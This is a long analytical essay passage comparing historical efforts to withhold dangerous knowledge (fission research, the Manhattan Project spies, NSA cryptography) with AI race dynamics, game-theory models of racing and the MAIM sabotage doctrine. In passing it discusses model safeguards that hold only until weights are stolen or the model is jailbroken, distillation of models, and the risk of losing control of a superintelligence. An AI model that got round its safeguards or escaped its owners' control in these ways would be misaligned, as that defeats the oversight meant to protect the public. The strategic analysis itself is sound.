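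Estimates of smaller shifts in timing are somewhat firmer. Ord thinks some individuals may have shifted the date of the bomb by a year or more, and he reports a common estimate that spying saved the Soviets one or two years. These are still judgments, but they rest on records of what each programme knew and when.

Who got the bomb first was the least predictable of the three. In early 1940 Germany had an army project and the Americans had a slow committee. Nazi persecution drove talented physicists abroad, and two of them alerted the British to the possibility of a bomb. The British then alerted the Americans. If the United States had waited until the war ended to build the bomb, the Soviet Union might plausibly have been first, and the world would have been very different even with the same weapon.

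### What carries over to AI

Only governments were customers for the atomic bomb. Ord compares a government's position to an auction in which every bidder pays, including the losers, because a programme that stopped halfway produced nothing of value. An AI company can sell each model while it develops a better one. In 2025 the largest American technology companies invested roughly $400 billion, mostly in AI data centres and chips, without needing a presidential order. That investment was more than 1 percent of US output, about three times the Manhattan Project's share at its peak.

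A single official therefore has less power over AI than Speer had over the German programme. If one company stops, its staff and investors can move to another. Hatz describes a 2022 model by Stafford and colleagues that combines an arms race with a patent race. The combination fits AI better than either kind of race alone, because companies want to profit from being first and governments fear that a rival will get there before them.

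However, the profit motive can be easier to influence than the fear of Hitler was. A legislature can make companies pay for the harm they cause or require a licence for the largest training runs, and investors may leave if returns disappoint. None of this would have made much difference to Frisch and Peierls. The history of the bomb therefore gives more reason to hope that people can change when superintelligence arrives and who builds it than that they can prevent it for good.

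The hydrogen bomb decision applies more directly to AI. Truman had to decide within months, and nobody had turned Fermi and Rabi's two-paragraph proposal into a plan he could use. A government that might one day want a conditional halt to AI development would have to work out the terms in advance.

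## Whether dangerous knowledge can be withheld

Years before any government proposed a treaty on atomic energy, Leo Szilard tried to delay the bomb by keeping physicists quiet. He thought of the chain reaction in 1933 and patented it the following year. Grace, in *Interview with Alex Wellerstein*, questioned this plan because a patent usually makes an invention public. In 1936 Szilard assigned the patent to the British Admiralty, which kept it secret. After Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann discovered fission, the patent was no longer enough, and Szilard needed the cooperation of people in several countries.

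### Szilard's campaign

Uranium could sustain a chain reaction only if each fission released spare neutrons. On 2 February 1939 Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris, who was likely to look for them. He warned that a chain reaction might lead to bombs, and promised to cable if American physicists agreed to hold back their results. Joliot-Curie didn't reply. By March two teams at Columbia University had found the neutrons, one led by Szilard and the other by Enrico Fermi. Fermi disliked the idea of secrecy but gave way to his colleagues, and Columbia asked the *Physical Review* to delay the papers. In Britain the physicist Patrick Blackett expected *Nature* and the Royal Society to cooperate too.

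Joliot-Curie and his colleagues Hans von Halban and Lew Kowarski had already reported the neutrons in *Nature* on 18 March. When the Americans cabled at the end of the month, Joliot-Curie answered that the proposal was reasonable but too late, because the American press already knew of related work in Washington. He also believed in open science, and his group wanted the credit. On 22 April the three published an estimate of 3.5 neutrons per fission. The true figure is about 2.5, but either is enough to suggest a chain reaction. Within days physicists in Göttingen and Hamburg wrote to the German authorities, and the Göttingen letter led to the secret meeting on fission on 29 April.

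The French refusal ended the campaign for the time being, and the Columbia papers were published too. If Joliot-Curie had agreed, the German programme might have started some months later. A longer delay seems unlikely, because Hahn's laboratory was in Berlin and physicists there could have measured the neutrons themselves.

Secrecy became easier once the war gave scientists a common enemy. By the summer of 1940, American journals were sending papers on fission to a committee under the physicist Gregory Breit, which decided what to hold back. Louis Turner of Princeton had worked out how a reactor could turn ordinary uranium into material for a bomb, but his paper was not published until 1946.

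In *New report* (2015), MIRI, a research institute that works on the dangers of advanced AI, announced a 72-page study by Katja Grace. She examined whether Szilard had foreseen a disruptive technology and reduced its risk, as people in AI safety often said. According to Hatz, she concluded that he achieved limited or ambiguous success at best. The secrecy campaign probably helped bring about the later censorship, and it made physicists more aware of how their work could be used. That seems fair. Szilard failed when he needed everyone's consent and did better when most of the people he asked were on the same side in a war.

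The halt in publication also revealed that there was something to hide. Early in 1942 a young Soviet physicist, Georgy Flyorov, noticed that American journals had stopped printing papers on fission and that the leading physicists no longer published in them. He concluded that the Americans were building a bomb, and wrote to Stalin to say so.

### What silence about graphite cost Germany

Szilard's best claim to success is persuading Fermi, after an angry argument, not to publish his 1940 measurement of how weakly pure graphite absorbs neutrons. A reactor that runs on natural uranium needs a material that slows neutrons without absorbing them, and the two practical choices were graphite and heavy water. Boron absorbs neutrons so strongly that a few parts per million can ruin the graphite. The Nuclear Museum's account of Szilard's career credits him and the graphite suppliers with identifying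 this impurity and dealing with it.

In January 1941 Walther Bothe in Heidelberg measured graphite that the Germans believed to be very pure, and found that it absorbed too many neutrons. The German programme kept relying on heavy water, which came from a single plant in Norway. In 1943 Norwegian commandos blew up the plant's heavy-water cells, and American bombers later attacked the plant. In 1944 saboteurs sank a ferry carrying much of the remaining heavy water. Germany never got a reactor to sustain a chain reaction.

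Another German physicist, Wilhelm Hanle, worked out that boron was the problem with the graphite, so withholding Fermi's number did not by itself stop the German reactor. Army officials seem to have decided that making purer graphite would cost too much when Norway could supply heavy water. If they had known Fermi's number, they might have seen that the expense was worth it. Even then they would have had only a reactor, and a bomb needed the huge industrial effort that the army had turned down by early 1942. Silence about graphite probably delayed the German reactor by a year or more and made little or no difference to the bomb.

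### Spies at Los Alamos

The Manhattan Project had fences, censors, armed guards and code names, but the Soviet Union still got the design of the plutonium bomb before the Americans tested it. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who came to Los Alamos with the British team, described the bomb to a Soviet courier in early 1945 and handed over a detailed account in June. Theodore Hall, a teenage physicist, independently passed on the main idea. The first Soviet bomb, tested in August 1949, was a close copy of the American one.

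David Holloway, the leading historian of the Soviet programme, shares the common view that the spies saved it one or two years. The American monopoly lasted four years and might have lasted five or six without spying, so the leak shortened it by between a fifth and a third. Spying saved no more time than that because the Soviets were also short of uranium. They had to find ore, build a reactor and make plutonium, and they tested the bomb soon after they had enough. Soviet physicists believed that about 100 tons of uranium oxide captured in Germany had saved them roughly a year, about as much as the lower estimate for the spies.

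The US government also gave some of the secret away. In August 1945 it published the Smyth Report, an official history that set out which methods of producing fissile material had worked. The Soviets translated it and printed tens of thousands of copies. Hiroshima had already revealed the most useful fact, that a bomb was possible.

Ord uses this record to argue against leaving most AI safety research until just before a laboratory can build very powerful AI. Some people have suggested this delay because researchers would then have the best systems to study and could work in secret. According to Hatz's summary, Ord objects that even with security as tight as at Los Alamos, the key ideas would leak at a similar rate, rivals would stay close behind, and very little time would be left to make the system safe.

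Most of the four-year monopoly came from the difficulty of producing plutonium, and an AI laboratory has no such protection for a finished model. A spy who stole the weights would get the equivalent of the bomb along with the blueprint, and would need only enough chips to run it. Four years is a long time to do research, but an AI laboratory couldn't count on a similar delay, so Ord's inference is probably stronger for AI than for the case he took it from.

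Secrecy also harms the people keeping the secret. In a 2021 study that Hatz reviews, Zaidi and Dafoe argue that it can badly damage an organisation's deliberation and the trust rivals need to cooperate. Truman's hurried decision on the hydrogen bomb, which very few people were allowed to discuss, fits their point about deliberation well.

### Codes and the NSA

Mathematics is harder to keep secret than bomb design because mathematicians don't need an industrial plant. The US National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, has tried to control cryptography research for half a century.

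In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford published a way for two strangers to agree on a secret key over an open line. The following summer an NSA employee, writing as a private citizen, warned the organisers of an academic conference that publishing such work could break arms export law. Stanford's lawyers thought they could defend a professor more easily than his students, so Hellman presented the students' papers himself, and he was never prosecuted. In 1978 the government put a secrecy order on a Wisconsin professor's encryption device, but withdrew it after protests. The NSA eventually settled for asking academics to show it their papers voluntarily before publication.

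A British mathematician had already invented much the same method. Clifford Cocks, at the code-breaking agency GCHQ, found it in 1973, and Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman of MIT found it again in 1977. GCHQ didn't admit this until 1997, but the idea itself had stayed secret for less than four years.

A method of attacking ciphers stayed secret much longer. In 1974 IBM researchers discovered the method, now called differential cryptanalysis, which looks for patterns in how small changes to a message alter its encrypted form. The NSA already knew about it and asked the researchers to keep it secret. Academics didn't publish it until about 1990. Few people outside government were studying how to break such ciphers in the 1970s, and hardly any of them had reason to suspect that the method existed.

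By the 1990s, the government accepted that people would have strong encryption and tried to keep a key to it. In 1993 the Clinton administration proposed the Clipper chip, which would scramble phone calls while two federal agencies held copies of the keys to give to police who had a warrant. The researcher Matt Blaze found in 1994 that a user could defeat the key-recovery system with less than an hour of computing and still use the encryption. Few people bought phones with the chip, free encryption software was already circulating abroad, and the government dropped the plan. It relaxed most of its export controls on encryption around 2000.

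### The events of December 2026

The latest dispute is over AI models that find weaknesses by themselves. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) openly described two attacks that researchers had found with an AI model. One significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and the other improved attacks on a simplified version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither attack affected systems in use.

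Later findings, by contrast, were kept secret for months. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had been telling the NSA since the summer about unexpectedly fast progress. They had not cracked the encryption that protects the internet, but thought they plausibly could with enough compute. The administration asked them to pause, partly because officials feared that China would steal the work. On 2 December the NSA urged an immediate move to post-quantum cryptography, the newer codes that resist quantum computers, and referred to discoveries by AI companies.

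Three days later Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI. Researchers at the two companies had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography in use. The weaknesses did not affect the new American post-quantum standards and posed no immediate threat to the public. The companies had restricted access to the findings and were not publishing their methods. They were moving their own systems to the new standards by mid-2027, several years early. They announced no pause in the statement, and cited with approval an article arguing against slowing research.

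Shafi Goldwasser, an MIT cryptographer who won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, wrote *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026). She accepts that researchers should be careful about how and when they disclose a weakness. But she objects to slowing the research itself, because people trust a code only after experts have tried hard to break it, and because nobody can assume that mathematics will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. She co-founded a company that sells encryption, but most academic cryptographers would probably agree with her.

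Accounts of what the NSA wants still conflict. Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters report, cites two unnamed sources who say that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have paused such work. The agency is considering requiring security clearances for people who do sensitive work, limiting what commercial users can do, and seeing any significant findings first. OpenAI's chief, Sam Altman, said the government was right to make such decisions. The security expert Christopher Soghoian predicted that the plan would fail because foreign companies would do the research anyway. The Straits Times' *US NSA says it is collaborating with AI firms to defend against* (2026) reports that on 8 December the agency said it was "not slowing down advances in technology". But DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats*,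 points out that the agency did not say whether it had asked for a pause.

On the same day, Anthropic barred customers from using its model Claude to find new ways of breaking widely used cryptography (CBS News, *Anthropic bars Claude from being used to crack encryption*). Paul Grubbs, a cryptographer at the University of Michigan, quotes the company's estimate that the new safeguards will affect fewer than 0.006 percent of sessions on one of its main models (Grubbs, 2026, *Un cri de cœur chiffré*), but cryptographers probably account for a good share of those sessions. Anthropic concedes that the safeguards may block legitimate work, including number theory and the design of new codes. Grubbs thinks they will hinder the people who have to replace the weak codes, and that large companies will negotiate exceptions while students and start-ups go without. Castro (2026), in *The Government Should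 Not Restrict AI Encryption Research*, makes a similar argument about government limits, which he thinks could leave Americans more exposed.

The critics are right that the mathematics will become public. Two companies found weaknesses within months of each other, though they haven't disclosed whether they found the same ones. But in this case a replacement is ready, so even a short delay in publishing the attack gives banks and governments time to switch first. That is a good reason to withhold the methods but a much weaker reason to stop the research, because defenders also need to know what else is broken.

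The warning will help attackers a little. Grubbs notes that *The New York Times* soon named elliptic-curve cryptography, a widely used family of codes, as an area of concern. A mathematician abroad now knows roughly where to look and that the search is likely to succeed, much as Soviet physicists did after Hiroshima.

### Withholding part of what a model can do

AI companies also withhold some of their models' capabilities from the public. On 9 November 2026 Anthropic released one underlying model under two names. Anyone can use Claude Fable 5.2, which has strong safeguards against misuse in hacking and biology. Organisations that work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Claude Mythos 5.2. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that OpenAI similarly planned to release Astra broadly but limit its strongest hacking abilities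 to trusted testers at first.

In both cases the knowledge is still in the model's weights. Safeguards can make the model refuse a request or can block its answer, but they work only while the company runs the model on its own computers and nobody steals or jailbreaks it.

The Chinese company Moonshot tried to keep the knowledge out from the start by removing material about cyberattacks before it trained Kimi K3.1 Pro. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reports that the model scored 81 percent on a hacking test instead of 90.5 percent. Its predecessor had scored 33 percent, so the filter took away only about a sixth of the improvement, probably because hacking draws on general programming skill, which Moonshot wanted to keep. Filtering worked much better for the biology model Evo 2, because the genomes of human viruses are a distinct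 body of data that developers can leave out.

Moonshot published the model's weights on 4 November, so a skilled group could restore some of what the company removed. Nielsen gave a similar warning about Evo 2. Moonshot still deserves credit for giving up performance it could have advertised.

Competitors can copy a model without getting its weights. In *distillation*, a developer asks a stronger model a huge number of questions and trains its own model to give similar answers. The copy picks up much of the skill for a fraction of what the original cost to develop. In September 2026 three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including Moonshot, of doing this on an industrial scale, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). One American official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models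 have caught up, but two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

Distillation copies only what appears in a model's answers. If Fable refuses to write an attack on a power grid, nobody can collect examples of such attacks from it, so its safeguards give some protection against copying as well as misuse. But they don't stop anyone from copying the general reasoning and programming ability in its ordinary answers, and judging by Moonshot's test, that ability is most of what a hacker needs.

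### How much time withholding buys

| What people withheld | How long outsiders went without it | How it ended |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neutrons from fission, 1939 | Weeks | The French group published |
| The neutron absorption of pure graphite, 1940 | Until the end of the war, though a German physicist found the main problem | Publication after the war |
| The plutonium bomb design, 1944–45 | Less than a year | Spies |
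| GCHQ's encryption method, 1973 | Under four years | Academics rediscovered it |
| Differential cryptanalysis, 1974 | About 16 years | Academics rediscovered it |
| Weaknesses found by AI, 2026 | Months so far | Details still secret |

These cases are not a fair sample, because they leave out secrets that are still being kept, but the differences among them make sense. Secrets lasted longest when few people were looking for the answer and outsiders didn't know it existed. When many capable groups were looking for the same answer, as in 1939, one group's refusal to cooperate was enough to end the secrecy.

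A weakness is more likely to stay secret when fewer laboratories are looking for it. As a rough illustration, suppose five laboratories are looking and each independently has a 30 percent chance of finding it in a given year. The chance that none of them finds it that year is 0.7⁵, or about 17 percent. If three stop looking, the chance rises to 0.7², or 49 percent. A pause by the three leading American companies could therefore nearly triple the chance of keeping such a secret for a year, but only to about even. The real chance is probably lower, because each new generation of models makes every laboratory more likely to find the weakness.

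Withholding knowledge also gains more time when builders need more than knowledge. The Soviets had the bomb's design in 1945 but needed four more years to make one. Compute plays the role in AI that the plutonium plant played for the bomb. A group without tens of thousands of advanced chips can do little with a stolen training method, but anyone who can afford to run a model can use its stolen or published weights.

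Withholding a general AI model's abilities can hardly delay their spread past the point when a competitor that won't withhold them catches up. Sources in the Reuters report mention estimates that put Chinese models about 90 days behind American ones, and one source thinks Anthropic has already lost nearly two months to the pause in cryptography. The 90 days refers to general ability, and China's lag in code-breaking could be longer or shorter. Still, a company that withholds a capability alone can probably expect to gain a few months, or perhaps a year if the capability depends on an idea that others haven't had. A few months is enough to patch widely used software or to start replacing a code, but not to solve a hard research problem. To gain several years, the company would need its competitors, including those in China, to withhold the capability too.

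## Whether rivals in a race still have a choice

A company can sincerely want every AI developer to slow down and still have good reason to go as fast as it can. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would support a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said he would prefer that as well, but that an enforceable agreement was very hard to get. In *Racing to Ruin*, the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) start from this exchange and try to explain why coordination is so hard.

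Dafoe's theory of competition explains why a rival that holds back alone tends to lose. But two rivals might be able to hold back together, depending largely on how dangerous each thinks the race is.

### A game with two builders

Suppose two builders must each choose to race or to hold back. If both hold back, the outcome is worth 6 to each. Winning the race safely is worth 10, and losing to a rival who wins safely is worth 0. A catastrophe is worth −20 to each of them, whoever caused it. Let *r* be the risk that a race ends in catastrophe.

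A builder who races while the other holds back can expect 10(1 − *r*) − 20*r*, or 10 − 30*r*. Holding back would bring 6, so a builder whose rival holds back does better to hold back too once *r* exceeds 4/30, about 13 percent.

If the rival is racing, a builder who holds back will lose the race and has an expected payoff of −20*r*. Racing gives an even chance of winning and an expected payoff of 5 − 25*r*, which is higher unless catastrophe is certain. The last column of the table shows how sure a builder must be that the rival will hold back for holding back to be the better choice.

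| Risk of catastrophe | Race alone | Both race | Hold back alone | Both hold back | Confidence needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 8.5 | 3.75 | −1 | 6 | No amount is enough |
| 20% | 4 | 0 | −4 | 6 | 67% |
| 50% | −5 | −7.5 | −10 | 6 | 19% |

Below 13 percent, the builders face a *prisoner's dilemma*. Each does better by racing, whatever the other does, so both race and end up worse off than if both had held back. Above 13 percent, they face a game of trust. Each wants to hold back if the other will and to race if the other won't, so two careful builders could end up either both holding back or both racing.

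The 13 percent threshold depends on invented payoffs. It would rise to 35 percent if winning were worth 20 instead of 10, and fall to about 4 percent if winning were worth 7. So people who disagree about how much a winner would gain also disagree about which game they are in.

The builders may also disagree about the risk. If one puts it at 5 percent and the other at 30 percent, the first will race whatever the other does. The second, knowing this, will race too, even though it values both racing at −2.5 and both holding back at 6. The more optimistic builder effectively decides for both, so persuading only one of them that the danger is high achieves little.

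The game leaves out two things that could favour restraint. First, a second racer might add to the danger, because each side would cut more corners. If the risk is 20 percent with one racer and 40 percent with two, joining the race is worth −5 and staying out is worth −4, so a builder should hold back even if the rival races. Second, a rival can respond to what the builder does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, object to treating the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma partly because racing makes the opponent more likely to race. At a 5 percent risk, racing is worth 8.5 to a builder who races alone, but only 3.75 if the rival notices and joins in.

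### What firms can see

Fudenberg and Koh study two firms that care only about profit. Better technology earns a firm more, but developing it further risks a disaster that ends both firms' profits for good. They find, much as in the simple game, that a firm keeps going whatever its rival does if the risk is low, but if the risk is high, it wants to stop only if its rival stops too.

A firm should stop development once the chance of disaster in another year exceeds the percentage by which that year would raise its profits if its rival made no progress. If the profit gain is 8 percent, the firm should continue when the chance of disaster is 5 percent and stop when it is 10 percent. When each firm can immediately see that the other has stopped, neither goes past this point, because each knows that if it stops, its rival will follow.

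In the model, racing forever can become self-enforcing if firms learn too slowly of a rival's decision to stop, and disaster is then certain. The same happens if each firm thinks its rival is too likely to be a fanatic who will never stop. Slightly better monitoring can make matters worse, because a firm that expects to learn quickly of its rival's decision may wait for the rival to stop first.

In a second paper, *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), firms can pause and restart while safety research advances at a steady speed. If the danger is high enough, the leading firm pauses to let safety catch up, even without a government order. Such pauses are harder to sustain when firms keep their best models private, because a firm can build a secret lead before its rival can respond. AI companies do use models internally before releasing them, so the length of that delay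 matters to competitors as well as customers.

### Racing to the precipice

In *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), unlike in the game with two builders, teams can make the race itself safer by choosing how careful to be. Each of *n* teams has a random capability between 0 and *μ* and picks a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus *s*. The team with the highest score builds the first AI, which works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

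In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. When *e* is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. They then calculate the *Nash equilibrium*, the set of choices in which no team could do better by changing only its own choice.

If teams don't know anyone's capability, including their own, each sets *s* at *μ*/(*en*), up to a maximum of 1, so safety falls as the number of teams or the enmity between them rises. A team with many rivals is unlikely to win, so it will rarely face the extra risk its own haste creates, but that haste still improves its chances of winning.

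The table applies their formulas to *μ* = 2, where the luckiest team has an advantage worth twice as much as abandoning every precaution.

| Teams and enmity | Risk if teams know nothing | Risk if each knows its own capability | Risk if everyone knows everything |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, *e* = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
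| Five teams, *e* = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Information about capabilities raises the danger because it lets a team see when cutting corners would help it win. If all capabilities are public, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by *e*, the enmity between teams, so a leader takes fewer precautions when a rival is close behind. At full enmity, a leader that is 0.3 ahead takes 30 percent of the possible precautions, which leaves a 70 percent chance of disaster.

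Extra teams usually increase the danger, but they can reduce it when capability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own. With *μ* = 6 and *e* = 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from about 2 percent to 0.5 percent. The risk falls because only weak teams gamble in that case, and a weak team is less likely to beat four others than to beat one.

Armstrong and colleagues' result about information depends on their assumption that the smallest lead guarantees victory. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) allows for luck. In its model, public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge only if small leads are nearly decisive. Otherwise it tends to reduce the danger, because rivals who discover that they are far apart compete less. The paper also finds that races generally become more dangerous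 as small leads matter more. Small leads in AI are not yet decisive, since a company that is three months behind can still sell its models, but they could become decisive if AI took over the research.

### Close rivals and desperate ones

Emery-Xu and colleagues find that the danger is greatest when rivals know they are evenly matched. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a 2022 paper by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, reaches a different conclusion about bitter enemies. A capable laggard that dreads losing may deploy a technology before it understands it, because waiting would mean losing. Catching up would let it be more cautious. If the two sides are only moderately hostile, or the laggard is too weak to have much chance of winning, it waits, and the danger rises when it catches up.

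The same paper finds that partial safety improvements can backfire. Suppose two governments leave a weapon unused because each thinks it has a 20 percent chance of causing a disaster. If researchers halve the risk and both governments then deploy the weapon, the chance of at least one disaster rises from zero to 1 − 0.9², or 19 percent. If the governments would have deployed the weapon anyway, the same research would have reduced the danger. Safety research is therefore most likely to encourage haste when fear of an accident is the main restraint.

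These results assume calculating players, and experiments with people are rare. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. The unsafe choice brought faster progress and more immediate reward, but added to a risk that could reach 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. Early habits, the opponent's choices and fear of falling behind all encouraged unsafe play, so a taste for risk alone could not explain it. But the risk fell only on the player who took it. People might behave more recklessly if others shared the harm, or more carefully if the harm were a real catastrophe.

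### The German bomb and the missile gap

The wartime race for the atomic bomb fits the simple game well. The Allies believed that Germany was racing, and in the game a side whose rival is racing does better to race too, at almost any level of risk. In November 1944 an American intelligence team found papers in Strasbourg showing that Germany was nowhere near a bomb, yet the Manhattan Project carried on. Its leaders thought the risk of igniting the atmosphere was close to zero, so racing alone still looked better to them than holding back. Learning that a rival is not racing leads people to stop only if they also think that racing is dangerous.

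In late 1957 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". He hoped that the Americans would give way if they thought they were far behind. The US Air Force estimated privately that the Soviet Union could have hundreds of intercontinental missiles as early as 1959, and John F. Kennedy made the "missile gap" an issue in the 1960 election. The gap actually favoured the United States, which had 40 missiles in 1961 to the Soviet Union's 4, according to Emery-Xu and colleagues.

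They argue that the bluff backfired because Khrushchev never proved his claim. Americans who feared they were behind, but couldn't be sure, had good reason to hurry. That explains the start of the build-up better than its size. Satellite photographs had disproved the gap by late 1961, but the United States went on to deploy more than 1,000 intercontinental missiles by 1967. Robert McNamara, the defense secretary, said that year that the country would not have needed so many if it had known the Soviets' plans, which satellites could not reveal even though they could count missiles.

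True information can speed up a race too. Before the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite in October 1957, President Eisenhower had given America's own satellite programme low priority. Afterwards the United States hurried, and its first attempt failed on the launch pad that December. The only loss from this haste was a rocket, and a launch succeeded the following month.

### Whether everyone wants the same prize

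The case for racing assumes that only the first to arrive gets the prize. RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* reports that many people in American national security see the contest with China as a sprint to a single finish line. The paper recommends preparing instead for a marathon, in which the advantage goes to the country that spreads AI most widely through its economy. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, writes that most reports on Chinese official thinking describe something closer to the marathon. Chinese experts expect a gradual competition in which using AI matters as much as having the best model, and in which giving models away can win influence abroad.

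If that is right, being first to superintelligence is worth less to China's leaders than many Americans assume, and less risk would be enough to make them hold back. But outsiders have limited knowledge of what those leaders think, and Mazarr accepts that a sudden breakthrough could change their minds.

China is not far behind the United States. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, put the gap at about six months in 2025, and estimates reported by Reuters in December 2026 put it at about 90 days. These estimates come from different people, so the gap may not have halved, but neither figure suggests a secure American lead.

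A short gap in time could still become a large gap in ability. At the pace METR estimated for Anthropic, 90 days now brings about as much progress as 170 days did before. If automated research made progress ten times faster, a rival 90 days behind would trail by as much progress as two and a half years brought at the old pace. Small leads would then start to matter, which is when races are most dangerous.

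The leading American companies are also close to each other in AI capability. OpenAI and Anthropic made discoveries in cryptography at nearly the same time, which would be surprising if either were far ahead. Both companies are trying to automate AI research, and they compete for the same customers and researchers, so they are more clearly pursuing the same goal than the two governments are.

Yet their leaders talk as if they were in the game of trust. Fudenberg and Koh recount that Amodei called in September 2026 for AI companies to pace development so that safety research could catch up. Sam Altman, Hassabis and Elon Musk soon voiced support, and more than 1,300 computer scientists signed a letter urging the US government to support an international effort to develop the necessary tools. Critics warned that government intervention could mainly protect the companies already ahead. A company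 gives up nothing by saying it would slow down if everyone else did, but Anthropic has since delayed a training run on its own.

Agreement among the leaders might not be enough. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2020 survey that found 72 projects in 37 countries working towards general AI, several run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Few of those projects could have afforded a large training run in 2026. But if the cost of matching today's most advanced systems falls, the number of projects matters more, because the outcome could then depend on the least cautious group able to build a dangerous system.

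The winner might not keep its lead for long, either. The American monopoly on the atomic bomb was short, and AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America’s National Security* (2025) points out that the arms race that followed brought the United States closer to destruction than ever before. Unlike the bomb, a superintelligence might let its owner stop anyone else from catching up, but only if the owner stayed in control of it.

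### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

A state that raced to build a superintelligence might gain nothing, because its rivals could sabotage the project. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief Eric Schmidt and technology executive Alexandr Wang argue that any great power would try to stop a rival from building one, because the rival could dominate everyone else if it kept control of the system and would endanger everyone if it lost control. Other states would spy on the project, then disrupt its training runs, and if necessary attack its data centres. The three call this situation *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction*, or MAIM, and hope that the threat alone would deter states from racing to build superintelligence.

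The name MAIM is modelled on mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which neither side attacks because the other could still retaliate. Under MAIM, however, a state would strike first to stop a project before it finished, rather than threaten retaliation. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) compares this to American efforts to disrupt Iran's nuclear programme.

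Nuclear deterrence also works best when each side's missiles are safe from attack, for instance in submarines, whereas MAIM requires each side's data centres to stay vulnerable. Under MAIM, a government that put its AI chips under a mountain would therefore look threatening to its rivals.

Wildeford and Delaney think AI differs too much from nuclear weapons for this kind of deterrence to work. Everyone can recognise a nuclear launch, but AI improves a little at a time, and no single improvement is an obvious reason to attack. Data centres might be hidden, and an attacker could not be sure of destroying a project for good. The threat might not be believable either, because the United States said in 2018 that it might answer a devastating cyberattack with nuclear weapons. China's leaders could decide that American dominance was a smaller risk than nuclear war.

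Hendrycks and Khoja reply that some of these objections judge MAIM by the wrong standard. A state that sabotages a project in advance doesn't need to survive an attack and retaliate, and the threat can deter whether or not anyone could prove who was responsible. They suggest drawing the line that nobody may cross at *intelligence recursion*, meaning AI research that runs with no human involvement. They expect superintelligence to follow months or years later, which would leave enough time to intervene. They add that a threat can work without an exact line, just as vague threats of retaliation seem to have protected the American power grid.

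Events in 2026 have made their proposed line look harder to use. The share of Anthropic's research led by its own model rose sharply between February and August, but a foreign government would have had no obvious month in which to act. OpenAI has publicly set a target date for an automated AI researcher, and nobody has treated the announcement as an act of aggression.

David Abecassis, in MIRI's *Refining MAIM*, doubts that sabotage could do more than slow a project down. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's enrichment plant, probably affected only 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have reached. In the war games he has seen, the United States and China sabotaged each other's projects and both kept going. He also finds the plan circular, because states are supposed to use the threat of attack to obtain inspections, but without inspections they can't tell when to threaten. He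 would draw the red line much earlier, at making advanced chips or assembling them in large data centres, which outsiders can see more easily.

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) are equally sceptical. In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, they argue that a state loses about as much by giving up its project under threat as by having it destroyed, so it might as well continue. The game with two builders supports this. At a 5 percent risk of catastrophe, racing alone is worth 8.5 and restraint is worth 6. If sabotage only returned both sides to restraint, a racer would get either 8.5 or 6 and would lose nothing by trying. If sabotage also destroyed equipment worth 5, the racer would get either 8.5 or 1, and a chance of sabotage above one in three would deter it. Sabotage therefore has to do further damage to deter a racer, and that damage makes war more likely.

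Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat would be useful even against a determined state, which would have to spend heavily on protecting its data centres and would reveal its intentions by doing so. Their more persuasive argument is that the danger comes from the race itself. Governments will spy on each other's AI projects and prepare to disrupt them whether or not anyone calls it a strategy, so it would be safer to discuss the limits in advance. That argument supports talking about sabotage more than relying on it. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, Jason Ross Arnold stresses how hard it is to observe a rival's progress. The US Air Force misjudged the number of Soviet missiles even though missiles are large and stand in the open, and a similar mistake under MAIM could lead to an attack.

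Mazarr wants the United States and China to promise not to attack each other's AI projects, stay roughly level, and make their societies harder to damage. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, similarly want the United States to prepare to withstand whatever a rival's AI can do, without trying either to win the race or to slow it. Such measures would reduce the fear of coming second, which drives much of the racing in the race models, but would do little about the danger that whoever comes first loses control of its AI.

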